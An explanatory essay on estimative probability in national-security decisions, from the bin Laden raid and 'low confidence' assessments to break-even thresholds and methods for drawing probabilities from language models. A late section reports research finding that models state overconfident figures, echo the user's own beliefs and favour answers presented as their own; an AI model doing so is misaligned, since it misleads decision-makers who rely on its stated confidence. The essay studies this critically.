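In the spring of 2011 American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a man they believed had once carried bin Laden's messages, who had said in a phone call that he was "with the same people as before". The compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reconstructed the debate over whether bin Laden was there from journalists' books about the raid.

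In a meeting that March, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team assigned to the hunt said 95%. Morell said 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, and some as low as 30% or 40%. The low figures came from a "red team" of analysts whose job was to attack the evidence. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. In an interview on the public radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman described this as a coin flip that implicitly gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

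#### What averaging does

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument starts with two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red and the other with 80. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a marble. The chance of red is half of 40% plus half of 80%, or 60%. An analyst who finds two estimates equally believable is in the same position, and would contradict herself by acting on anything other than 60%. If she finds the higher estimate twice as believable, the answer is 67%. In general, with a weight w for each estimate p, and weights that add up to 1,

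combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69% when weighted equally. To get down to 50%, Obama would have had to give the red team's 40% about three-quarters of the weight. The 69% is rough because it counts each estimate once, although most people in the room favoured 80%. An average of everyone's opinions would probably have been higher.

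Averaging assumes the advisers have seen the same evidence. Morell said that in this case they had, and he attributed their differences to past experience. He had worked on the Iraqi weapons estimates and had grown wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism officers had recently had successes.

When advisers hold different evidence, the average of their estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5% estimate that one country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that both would presumably go higher if they shared what they knew. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined probability is about 84%, far above the average of 35%. So before the colonel averages two estimates about the *Orsa*, he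 should find out whether one analyst has the photograph and the other has the intercepted call.

How to weight the estimates is open to dispute. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team because it was told to be sceptical, though they accept that red teams are sometimes right. A president might equally discount the head of the hunt, who had the most invested in success. Advisers who know that someone will average their figures also have a reason to exaggerate. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that advisers could already do this, and that the staff are better placed than the president to notice it. They suggest making one team member a "synthesizer", who would judge how plausible each estimate is instead of analysing the intelligence, so that the leader receives a single figure.

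Averaging analysts' estimates is appropriate only for probabilities. If analysts disagree about how many people are in a building, the average may describe a situation that none of them thinks possible. A planner needs to know each possible number and its likelihood.

#### Two kinds of doubt in one set of numbers

Obama was unsure whether bin Laden was in the compound, and also unsure how good the evidence was. The spread of figures reflected both doubts. A president who saw his advisers disagree widely could easily treat the disagreement as a reason to move towards 50%, although an average of 69% does not support that. Officials' language encouraged this. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, described the estimates as percentages of confidence, four years before he signed the directive that tells analysts to keep probability and confidence separate.

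People also tend to say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Some adjust a probability out of caution, which causes trouble because caution can lower an estimate or raise it. Someone worried about raiding the wrong house will lower the probability that bin Laden is inside, while someone worried about a terrorist attack will raise the probability that one is coming. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader's fear of a bad outcome should affect the decision but not the estimate of what is true.

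They suggested telling the president the likelihood and, separately, how far that estimate might move if he waited, which they call responsiveness. Their three invented examples all start from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound.

| New intelligence expected within a month | Where the estimate might stand at the end of the month | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | Weakest |
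| Probably minor | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 0% (5% chance) | Stronger |
| Possibly decisive | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) | Strongest |

The future estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expected their figure to rise should raise it now. The rows differ only in what the president would gain by waiting. In the *Orsa* case, the prime minister would be in the bottom row if a midnight drone flight might show what is inside the crates. If bad weather grounded the drone, she would be in the top row, with the same probability but a much weaker reason to delay.

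This seems to have mattered to Obama. When officials first told him about the compound in the autumn of 2010, he asked them to look for other ways to collect information. By the spring they had run out of useful ones, and the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance was growing every week. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

#### Did Obama misread his advisers?

Obama's "50/50" remark is better documented than anything Kennedy is supposed to have thought, but its meaning is unclear. Obama may have believed that the chance was one in two, in which case he departed from his advisers' collective view without giving a reason. Or he may have meant that arguing over percentages was no longer useful. He asked Morell why his figure was so much lower than the team leader's and got a clear answer, which suggests that he was not confused. Since he approved the raid at 50%, he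 would probably have given the same order if his briefing had said 69%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer the last point by saying that a good result does not prove a good process. They are right, and the next decision might depend on the difference between 50% and 69%. Still, the case is stronger evidence of a bad briefing than of a harmful misunderstanding.

The authors later changed their emphasis. In 2014 they argued that weak evidence should hardly affect a decision, except by changing the value of waiting, because a gambler should not care whether the odds are well founded or merely the best guess. In 2017 they still described this as the position of classical decision theory, but added that public decisions have an ethical side. A jury should not convict someone merely because guilt is likely, and many people think a government should not kill on a strong hunch. If Obama's briefing had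 given only a single percentage and a statement of responsiveness, it would have left out this ethical side.

### "Low confidence" in Syria, Covid-19 and Iran

In 2007, American officials learned that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by Friedman and Zeckhauser, Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, describes briefing George W. Bush. He told Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme. But he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, "So I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush replied that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, that low confidence made it hard to claim one, and that the United States would not strike.

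Bush seems to have understood both ratings correctly. Hayden was almost certain, and Bush treated "low confidence" as a standard of proof, not as doubt about Hayden's conclusion. Near-certainty with low confidence can make sense when an analyst knows a great deal about the world and little about the case, although the National Intelligence University's researchers called the pairing nonsensical. For example, a doctor can be almost sure that a patient does not have a very rare disease before running any tests.

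This evidence is weak in the way memoirs usually are, because Hayden was describing his own briefing. Bush also had other reasons to hold back. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk, and Israel destroyed it later that year. Bush may have been more cautious than he was before invading Iraq because of four years of war there, rather than because the confidence statements were clearer.

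The phrase "low confidence" reached a much wider audience in 2025. In January the CIA announced that it assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. The agency had not previously taken a side. The announcement put a modest claim about likelihood and a warning that the evidence was thin in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids. Many headlines reported that the CIA favored a laboratory leak, and the warning appeared only further down in the articles. In April the White House put up a web page that presented the leak as the true origin.

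This is weak evidence that leaders misread the CIA. The White House relied largely on a congressional investigation, and officials who had long favoured the leak theory had strong reason to quote only the half of the sentence that helped them. Headlines can't show what ordinary readers understood by "low confidence".

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. Within days the press obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months. The agency had low confidence in this estimate, as one would expect so soon after a strike on deeply buried buildings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed the low confidence when he played the finding down.

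Low confidence was a good reason to expect the finding to change, but it did not support the claim of obliteration, because thin evidence leaves room for error in both directions. Trump called the intelligence inconclusive and then said the damage had amounted to obliteration, which suggests that he recognised the uncertainty and overrode it. However, the public knows the assessment only from leaks and officials' remarks, and both sides had a motive to emphasise the part that suited them. The 2026 war with Iran has yet to produce a comparable case. Published accounts describe tools and targets in some detail, but they don't reliably record the odds that advisers gave the president or how he understood them.

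### What studies of readers have found

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher knows exactly what each reader saw. In August 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser presented three invented decisions to 223 people at the National War College in Washington, which trains mid-career officers and officials. About a third were civilians, and 12% were officers from other countries. The decisions concerned a raid to free five hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and a restriction on air travel after reports of a plot.

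In each description, the researchers randomly varied the probability (60% or 75% in the hostage case), how much reliable evidence the analysts had (little or a lot), how much they disagreed (significantly or hardly at all), and whether they thought further investigation could change their view. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate whether leaders should approve the action, whether they should gather more information first, and how hard the action would be to defend ethically and in public.

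A higher probability, less disagreement among analysts and a lower chance that their view would change each raised participants' support for acting. More reliable evidence also seemed to raise it, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). When analysts thought their view could change, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed (5.32 against 5.19 on the scale). When more work was unlikely to help, support for delay was higher with disagreement (5.01) than without it (4.31).

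So experienced officials can handle several kinds of uncertainty when someone spells each out in ordinary language. The experiment could not show whether they mistake low confidence for low probability, because they never saw the phrase "low confidence" and nobody asked them afterwards how likely they thought it was that the hostages were there. An officer who read "little reliable evidence" and mentally lowered the probability from 75% to 60% would have given much the same answers as one who left it at 75%.

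In a companion study, 1,000 Americans from an online survey platform made political forecasts and rated how reliable their evidence was, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much their answer might change. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When they estimated Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, they thought they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people would disagree. This shows that untrained people can draw these distinctions when they make estimates themselves, though not necessarily when they read somebody else's one-word rating.

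Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that national security professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering information, contrary to the fear that exact numbers make leaders overbold. But when participants had to produce their own probabilities, numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest forecasters.

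Senior officials' complaints about sentences that combined the two ratings are the most direct sign that real readers struggle with the ratings. ODNI's 2024 paper cites one example, feedback on reporting about Russia and Ukraine in 2014. It also quotes an analyst who said the agencies were trying to communicate on one scale "concepts that require at least two scales". The officials' comments remain unpublished, so it is impossible to tell whether the officials drew the wrong conclusion or were merely irritated.

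None of these studies sampled heads of government. The closest in rank were ten Norwegian users of intelligence, mostly generals and admirals, two of them recently retired. Isaksen and McNaught interviewed them at length for *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* and also spoke to eight analysts. Most of the senior officers preferred likelihood expressed in words, but the interviews did not establish whether they connected those words with the percentages on the official scale. They found analytic confidence opaque, and one said that analysts lacked a disciplined way to arrive at it or explain it. None could give a concrete example of anyone weighing or combining the separate uncertainties in an assessment.

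The researchers chose ten officers for their experience, all from one country and one profession, so the sample cannot represent prime ministers, who have usually had far less practice with intelligence reports. The researchers also did not test whether low confidence made the officers think an event less likely. The interviews do show what such readers want. Several officers complained that analysts piled up facts and avoided saying what would probably happen. Senior officers and analysts agreed that a commander needs to know whether collecting more intelligence would reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision, and Obama's advisers could have told him that in a sentence.

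## Breaking a recommendation into statements that can be given a probability

The officers in the Norwegian interviews wanted analysts to commit to a view of what would probably happen. The planning system's 85% confidence in its own recommendation isn't a forecast of that kind. Suppose the colonel asks the naval staff for separate probabilities. They estimate an 80% chance that missile parts are aboard the *Orsa* and a 90% chance that a boarding would succeed without deaths. They put the chance that the navy and another state's forces exchange fire within 14 days at 10% if the prime minister orders the boarding and 3% if she doesn't.

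The 85% matches none of the figures for the cargo, the operation or its consequences. The chance that parts are aboard and the boarding also succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, if neither makes the other more or less likely. The average of 80% and 90% is 85%, but averaging the chances of two different things doesn't give the probability of either. No one can put a probability on boarding being the best option without first deciding how bad it would be to board a ship full of irrigation pumps.

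### Writing statements that someone could check

To break up a recommendation, the staff name each fact or event, set a deadline, define what would make the statement true and state the condition, such as "if the prime minister gives the order". They then do the same for the main alternative, which is often doing nothing, and leave the leader to weigh the drawbacks. ODNI similarly asks American analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can later judge their accuracy.

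*An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes a useful test of wording. Israel's foreign minister wanted to know what might follow if American-brokered talks with Egypt failed. Zvi Lanir, who ran a planning centre in the ministry, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman listed events that could seriously worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria. They kept only those that passed a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event would happen. "The boarding goes well" would fail, because the clairvoyant would need to ask whether a sailor's broken arm counts. Lanir and Kahneman also dropped any event whose probability the talks could not affect, which kept the list short.

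The staff's figures for the *Orsa* could pass the test in this form.

| Statement | What counts as true | If she orders the boarding | If she lets the ship go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile parts are aboard at 4 a.m. | An inspector who opened every crate would find at least one | 80% | 80% |
| The boarding succeeds without deaths | By noon the navy has searched the whole ship and nobody on either side has died | 90% | Does not apply |
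| The navy and another state's forces exchange fire | Each side fires at the other within 14 days; warning shots do not count | 10% | 3% |

The statement about the cargo has the same 80% probability in both columns because her order cannot change what is in the crates. If she lets the ship go, people may never learn whether the statement was true, but it is still clear enough to be either true or false.

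Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest splitting a question that has more than two possible answers into yes-or-no questions. "What is in the crates?" becomes "Are missile parts aboard?", "Are the crates full of pumps?" and so on. Asking about the pumps as well is a useful check, because officials tend to say yes to whatever possibility they are asked about.

An analyst who doubts that she can give a number can compare bets. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe an urn of 100 marbles, some of them red. She chooses between a prize if her statement proves true and the same prize if someone draws a red marble. If she prefers the urn when it holds 90 red marbles and her own statement when it holds 70, her probability lies between 70% and 90%, and changing the mix narrows the range further. The range describes only what she believes, and she may be wrong.

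### Comparing the order with doing nothing

The figures for an exchange of fire are conditional probabilities. Each is the probability of one statement assuming that another is true, here that the prime minister has or has not given the order. She needs both figures. If she sees only the 10%, she could think that letting the ship go carries no risk. If she hears only that boarding more than triples the risk, she can't tell how small the risk is. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, a report of a talk by Friedman, gives the example of drug companies that advertise a lower risk of heart attack when the risk may have fallen only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,005.

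Generals make similar claims about strategy. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues point out that even the best available chance of success may not be worth taking. Obama needed to know whether the extra soldiers would raise the chance of a good outcome by enough to justify their cost, and McChrystal did not address that explicitly in his report.

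Friedman and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy it is to leave out the comparison with not acting. In one version of their hostage scenario, participants read that there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound and, if they were, an 80% chance that special forces could bring them out alive. There was a 50% chance that American soldiers would be wounded or killed, and a 35% chance that nearby civilians would be. If the raid failed, there was a 95% chance that the captors would execute the hostages. Participants had to work out for themselves that the chance of a rescue was 52% (0.65 × 0.80). They also had no estimate of what would happen to the hostages without a raid, so they could not tell how much the raid would improve the hostages' chances.

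### The break-even probability

The prime minister needs more than a probability to decide whether to board. Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that supporting any foreign policy decision means believing that its chances of success are high enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. How high they must be depends on how she values the possible outcomes.

Count letting the ship go as zero. Let G be how good it would be to seize the parts, L how bad it would be to board an innocent ship, and p the probability that parts are aboard. The expected result of boarding is

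p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose the prime minister thinks boarding an innocent ship would be three times as bad as seizing the parts would be good. If the value of seizing the parts, G, is 1, then L is 3, and boarding is worthwhile only if the probability that the ship is carrying the parts is above 75%. At 80% the expected result is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

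| How bad boarding an innocent ship is, compared with how good seizing the parts is | Break-even probability | Better choice if the estimate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Board |
| Three times | 75% | Board |
| Four times | 80% | Neither |
| Nine times | 90% | Let the ship go |

A leader with a threshold of 75% should board whether the true probability is 80% or 95%, but not if it is 70%. So the briefer's most useful work is to find out how safely the estimate exceeds the threshold, for instance by checking whether past estimates of 80% proved right only 70% of the time.

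Doctors use the same rule of acting only when a probability reaches a threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. That means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%. Another man with the same risk might reasonably refuse, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds.

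Working backwards also reveals the value judgment in the planning system's advice. If there is an 80% chance that the ship is carrying the parts, and only the cargo matters, "board the ship" is right only for someone who thinks that boarding an innocent ship is less than four times as bad as seizing the parts is good. Nobody on the staff chose that ratio, and it doesn't appear on the page. A prime minister who put the ratio at five would need a probability above 83%, so she could accept every fact on the page and still be right to reject the recommendation.

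Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make the same distinction between estimating and valuing in *Prediction and Judgment*. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, describes judgment in this sense as determining the best way to act in line with goals and values. For the *Orsa*, the system may help estimate the 80%, but the ratio is up to the prime minister, who answers to voters for it.

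The simple case favors boarding by only 0.2, and it leaves out deaths and the wider clash. If a boarding that goes wrong does extra harm of d, on a scale where seizing the parts is worth 1, its 10% chance subtracts 0.1 × d, so boarding is no longer worthwhile once d exceeds 2. The order also raises the chance of an exchange of fire by 7 percentage points. If the leader thinks such a clash would be three times as bad as seizing the parts would be good, this subtracts 0.21, which is enough on its own to make boarding the worse choice.

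The same arithmetic applies to waiting for the midnight drone flight. If the flight showed in time what is in the crates, she could board if the parts were there and hold off if they were not. Leaving the other risks aside, the expected result would be 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, compared with 0.2 for boarding at once.

### Objections to breaking up the recommendation

The 72% assumes the two statements are independent, but smugglers with missile parts may resist boarding more fiercely than sailors with pumps. For the *Orsa*, this can't change the answer much. If all the failed boardings happened on ships with parts aboard, the chance of parts and a successful boarding would be 80 − 10 = 70%. If none did, it would be 80%. The possible error grows as more statements are combined. Five statements that are each 90% likely are all true 59% of the time if they are independent, but without that assumption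 the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

The remedy is to ask a conditional question, such as "If parts are aboard, how likely is the boarding to succeed?" Multiplying that answer by the 80% gives the right result without assuming independence. People find such questions hard, though. Lanir and Kahneman interviewed 19 intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff, after giving them detailed instructions on conditional probability. The experts said that failed talks would make war more likely, but not that failed talks would make the governments of Jordan or Saudi Arabia more likely to fall. Yet they would surely have agreed that a war would destabilise both. Decades later, the two researchers concluded that the experts had answered an easier question by judging only the direct effect of failed talks. Naval staff could make the same mistake by leaving out what might follow an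 exchange of fire. Asking about each step in the sequence of events would probably help, though the Israeli exercise did not test that.

Leaders also rarely say how bad they think a mistake would be. Lanir and Kahneman thought it "completely unrealistic" to get formal values from decision-makers on strategic questions. With the break-even calculation, the colonel only has to ask the prime minister whether boarding an innocent ship would be more than four times as bad as seizing the parts would be good, and she can answer yes or no.

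This does not help with a leader who has no interest in the numbers. When the Israeli ministry's director-general read that failed talks would raise the chance of war with Syria by 10 points, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." A decision analyst would count that increase as a tenth of the harm of an all-out war. The foreign minister was also indifferent to the figures, but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgments surprised him and made him reconsider. Some leaders may prefer not to know. Friedman thinks most officials are honest about uncertainty, and that those who hide their doubts to make a choice look clearer are mainly at the highest levels of government. If a prime minister won't answer the question about costs, the briefer should not answer it for her, but he can show her the table of ratios and let her choose.

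Some practitioners think this exercise is unrealistic. A CIA-published review of Friedman's book objected that officials rarely reopen an entire policy to ask how likely it is to succeed. If the prime minister's cabinet decided months ago to stop smuggled weapons at sea, the staff would be asked only how to board the ship. But the staff can include a column for letting the ship go without reopening that policy, because the column concerns only whether the policy applies to this ship.

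James Mattis, a general who later became defense secretary, raised a more radical objection when he wrote that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. Friedman replies that if this were strictly true, nobody could say that one option was more likely to work than another. Anyone who recommends boarding has therefore already made a prediction. This is a good answer to a planner who offers advice but refuses to give odds, though the odds may still be inaccurate.

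Time is the most practical difficulty. The Israeli exercise took two working days of interviews, averaging three hours each, and three or four more days to produce a report. The prime minister has about six hours. But Lanir and Kahneman covered 22 events under five possible outcomes of the talks, while the *Orsa* decision needs only three statements. A navy that regularly boards ships can agree the wording, the deadlines and what counts as true long before a ship sails. That night, the staff would only have to fill in the figures, though if hurried they may be tempted to ask the planning system for those too.

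## Getting a probability from a language model

The naval staff can get a probability for the *Orsa*'s cargo from the planning system in seconds, but the several ways of doing so may give different figures. Each requires a checkable statement, such as "missile parts are aboard at 4 a.m.", rather than a recommendation.

Researchers developed these methods mostly on exam-style questions, so the result is usually the chance that the model's answer is correct. For a yes-or-no statement, this is easy to convert into the probability that the statement is true. If the model answers "yes" and the method gives 80%, the probability that parts are aboard is 80%. If the model answers "no" and the method gives 70%, the probability is 30%. A slide that shows only "70% confident" without the answer would leave the prime minister unable to tell whether the probability that parts are aboard is 70% or 30%.

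The methods are recent. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) traces the practice of asking a model for its confidence to a 2022 paper by Lin, Hilton and Evans. That year, Kadavath and colleagues also had models grade their own answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared the confidence a model states with its internal probabilities, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar worked out how to group repeated answers by meaning.

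### Six ways to obtain a figure

The simplest way is for the officer to type in the evidence and the statement and ask for a number from 0 to 100. This takes one request and works with any model. Tian's group had the model consider several possible answers before rating one. For the *Orsa*, that would mean asking about pumps and ordinary machinery as well as missile parts.

Some researchers instead have the model choose from a list of phrases. In the prompt used in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees its earlier answer and must choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without explanation. "Likely" means 60–70% on that list and 55–80% in the American directive, so a naval staff would have to substitute its own service's scale.

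If nobody asked for a number, the officer can get one from the hedging in the text. A person or a second model assigns a percentage to phrases such as "it appears" or "almost certainly". This works on advice that already exists and takes little effort, but it measures only how sure the text sounds to whoever reads it, and Kent's colleagues gave one phrase values from 20% to 80%. If a model hedges every sentence, the hedging gives no signal, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

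A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment (token) in its answer. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and ten give 0.35, though the longer answer may be no more doubtful. Researchers often correct for this by taking the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, which brings both examples back to 0.9. An officer can avoid the problem by asking for a one-word answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, then counting only those two words, the probability of "yes" is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. The staff need access to the token probabilities, which ordinary chat windows don't show.

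The staff can also ask the model whether its own answer is true. They show it the question and its answer in a second request and read the probability it gives to the word "True", which requires access to its internal probabilities. This rating can depend on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite experiments in which models trained for conversation were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. An officer who asks the planning system "Are you sure?" about its own recommendation will probably get a higher figure than one who presents it as a colleague's draft.

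Sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. If 16 of 20 answers are "yes", the estimate is 80%. For longer answers, someone has to group those that mean the same thing before counting. Twenty requests cost about twenty times as much as one. If the model would answer "yes" 80% of the time in the long run, a sample of 20 will typically land within about nine points of that, and a sample of 100 within about four. A planning officer who runs a request several times and keeps only the answer that reads best loses the information about how much the answers varied.

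Agreement between samples measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked a small Google model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The most frequent answer was wrong for 893 questions (45%). A larger model would do better on trivia, but repeated sampling would never reveal that the photograph of the *Orsa* is four days old.

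The last option is to compare several models. Suppose that three models each judge cargoes correctly 80% of the time, that a cargo was initially as likely to contain parts as not, and that all three models answer "yes". If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still 80%. For models that learned from much of the same text and are reading the same file, the chance will be between the two, and the staff can find out where only by comparing the models' past errors. Without that comparison, it is safer to average the models' probabilities, as with analysts who have seen the same evidence, than to treat agreement as confirmation.

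| Method | What the staff need | Cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Any access to the model | One request | The number the model generates after that text |
| Reading hedging words | The finished text and a key to the words | A reader's time | How sure the text sounds to that reader |
| Token probabilities | The model's internal probabilities | One request | How likely the model was to produce that wording |
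| Asking if the answer is true | The model's internal probabilities | Two requests | How the model rates a finished answer |
| Sampling | Any access, and a way to group answers | Ten or more requests | How consistently the model answers |
| Comparing models | Access to several models | One or more requests per model | Agreement, which shared errors can inflate |

### Whether the stated number reports anything inside the model

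Some critics, including Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, regard a stated confidence as merely more text. All three work for Duo Dimensio, and the paper promotes the company's alternative kind of system, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their other point applies to every method in the table. A model that reads an analyst's one-sentence description of a photograph cannot recover what the analyst left out.

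Research on models' internals only partly supports the critics. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues found that a model forms a representation of confidence while producing its answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and draws on this stored signal when it states one. The signal also explained a substantial part of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not. So the model does not simply make up the number when asked, but it remains unclear how well the stored signal predicts whether the answer is correct.

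Miao and Ungar looked for a better probability inside three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As a model processes a question, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar had a model answer each question 50 times to measure its success rate. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict that rate from the activations. In the Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual success. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state.

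The weights of a probe can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity between the accuracy arrow and the stated-confidence arrow stayed below 0.04 throughout the model. This proves little on its own, because two random arrows in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten arrows for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random sets would be. The models contained usable information about whether they would get a question right, but their stated confidence reflected little of it.

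The two signals conflicted when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Their similarity, measured slightly differently, reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning contaminates confidence and advise asking for the two separately. That advice is easy to follow, but their combined prompt requested the rating before the solution, so the experiment did not test a model that argues for a page and then gives a number, as the planning system does.

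Miao and Ungar also corrected the models' stated confidence. For each question, they adjusted the model's activations until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. They measured the result by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 15 points to 4 for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. A navy could only do this if it controlled the model's internals and had many questions with known answers. Miao and Ungar leave open whether larger models work the same way.

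Cacioli tried to close the gap by training, and registered his plan and success criteria before he collected any evaluation data. He started from a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions but got only 57% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, close to guessing. A probe of its activations reached 0.805, so here too the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect. For each training question, he counted how many of ten sampled answers were correct, converted the count to a confidence target from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to state that target.

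The planned version failed. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and the model answered fewer questions correctly. Cacioli had trained only on questions where the most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model had no examples of when to be unsure. When he repeated the training with the difficult questions included, the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The retry was not part of the registered plan, so it needs replication. It also lowered accuracy on the trivia questions by 7.5 points, and the model learned to state almost only 5% or 95% confidence. Of the answers it gave at 95%, 77% were right.

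His paper also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. This supports sampling less than it appears to, because the figure comes from counting correct answers, which requires the answer key. Staff with a question about the *Orsa* can count only how often the answers agree.

If a confidence figure is a judgement about an answer, it should change when the answer's meaning changes, but not when only the phrasing does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this on eleven models, using general-knowledge and science questions. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated numbers, token probabilities, self-grading and probes, but not sampling. Most of the methods gave similar figures when the instructions or the wording of an answer changed but the meaning did not. However, the figures often hardly moved when the meaning of the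 answer changed.

Standard scores can miss this fault. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that looked only at how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. An 85% for the *Orsa* could likewise mean only that questions about crates at smuggling ports seem easy. As a rough check, the officer can ask for the probability that parts are aboard and, in a separate request, for the probability that none are. If the two figures add up to 170%, neither is reliable enough to put on a slide.

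### Why models sound sure, and attempts to train it out

Part of the explanation is how developers score models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so a developer who tunes a model to score well is tuning it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

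Developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer, which adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this can make a model's confidence follow the user's own beliefs. If an officer begins a request with "we think this ship is carrying missile parts", that wording may raise the probability the model gives, which would then appear to confirm the officer's suspicion.

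Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured the confidence stated by three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They collected ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the models gave the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

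The obvious remedy is to reward honest figures during training with a proper scoring rule. Two 2025 methods do this, both based on the Brier score: ConfTuner, by Li and colleagues, and RLCR, by Damani and colleagues. Under RLCR, an answer earns

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, while a wrong one at 20% loses only 0.04.

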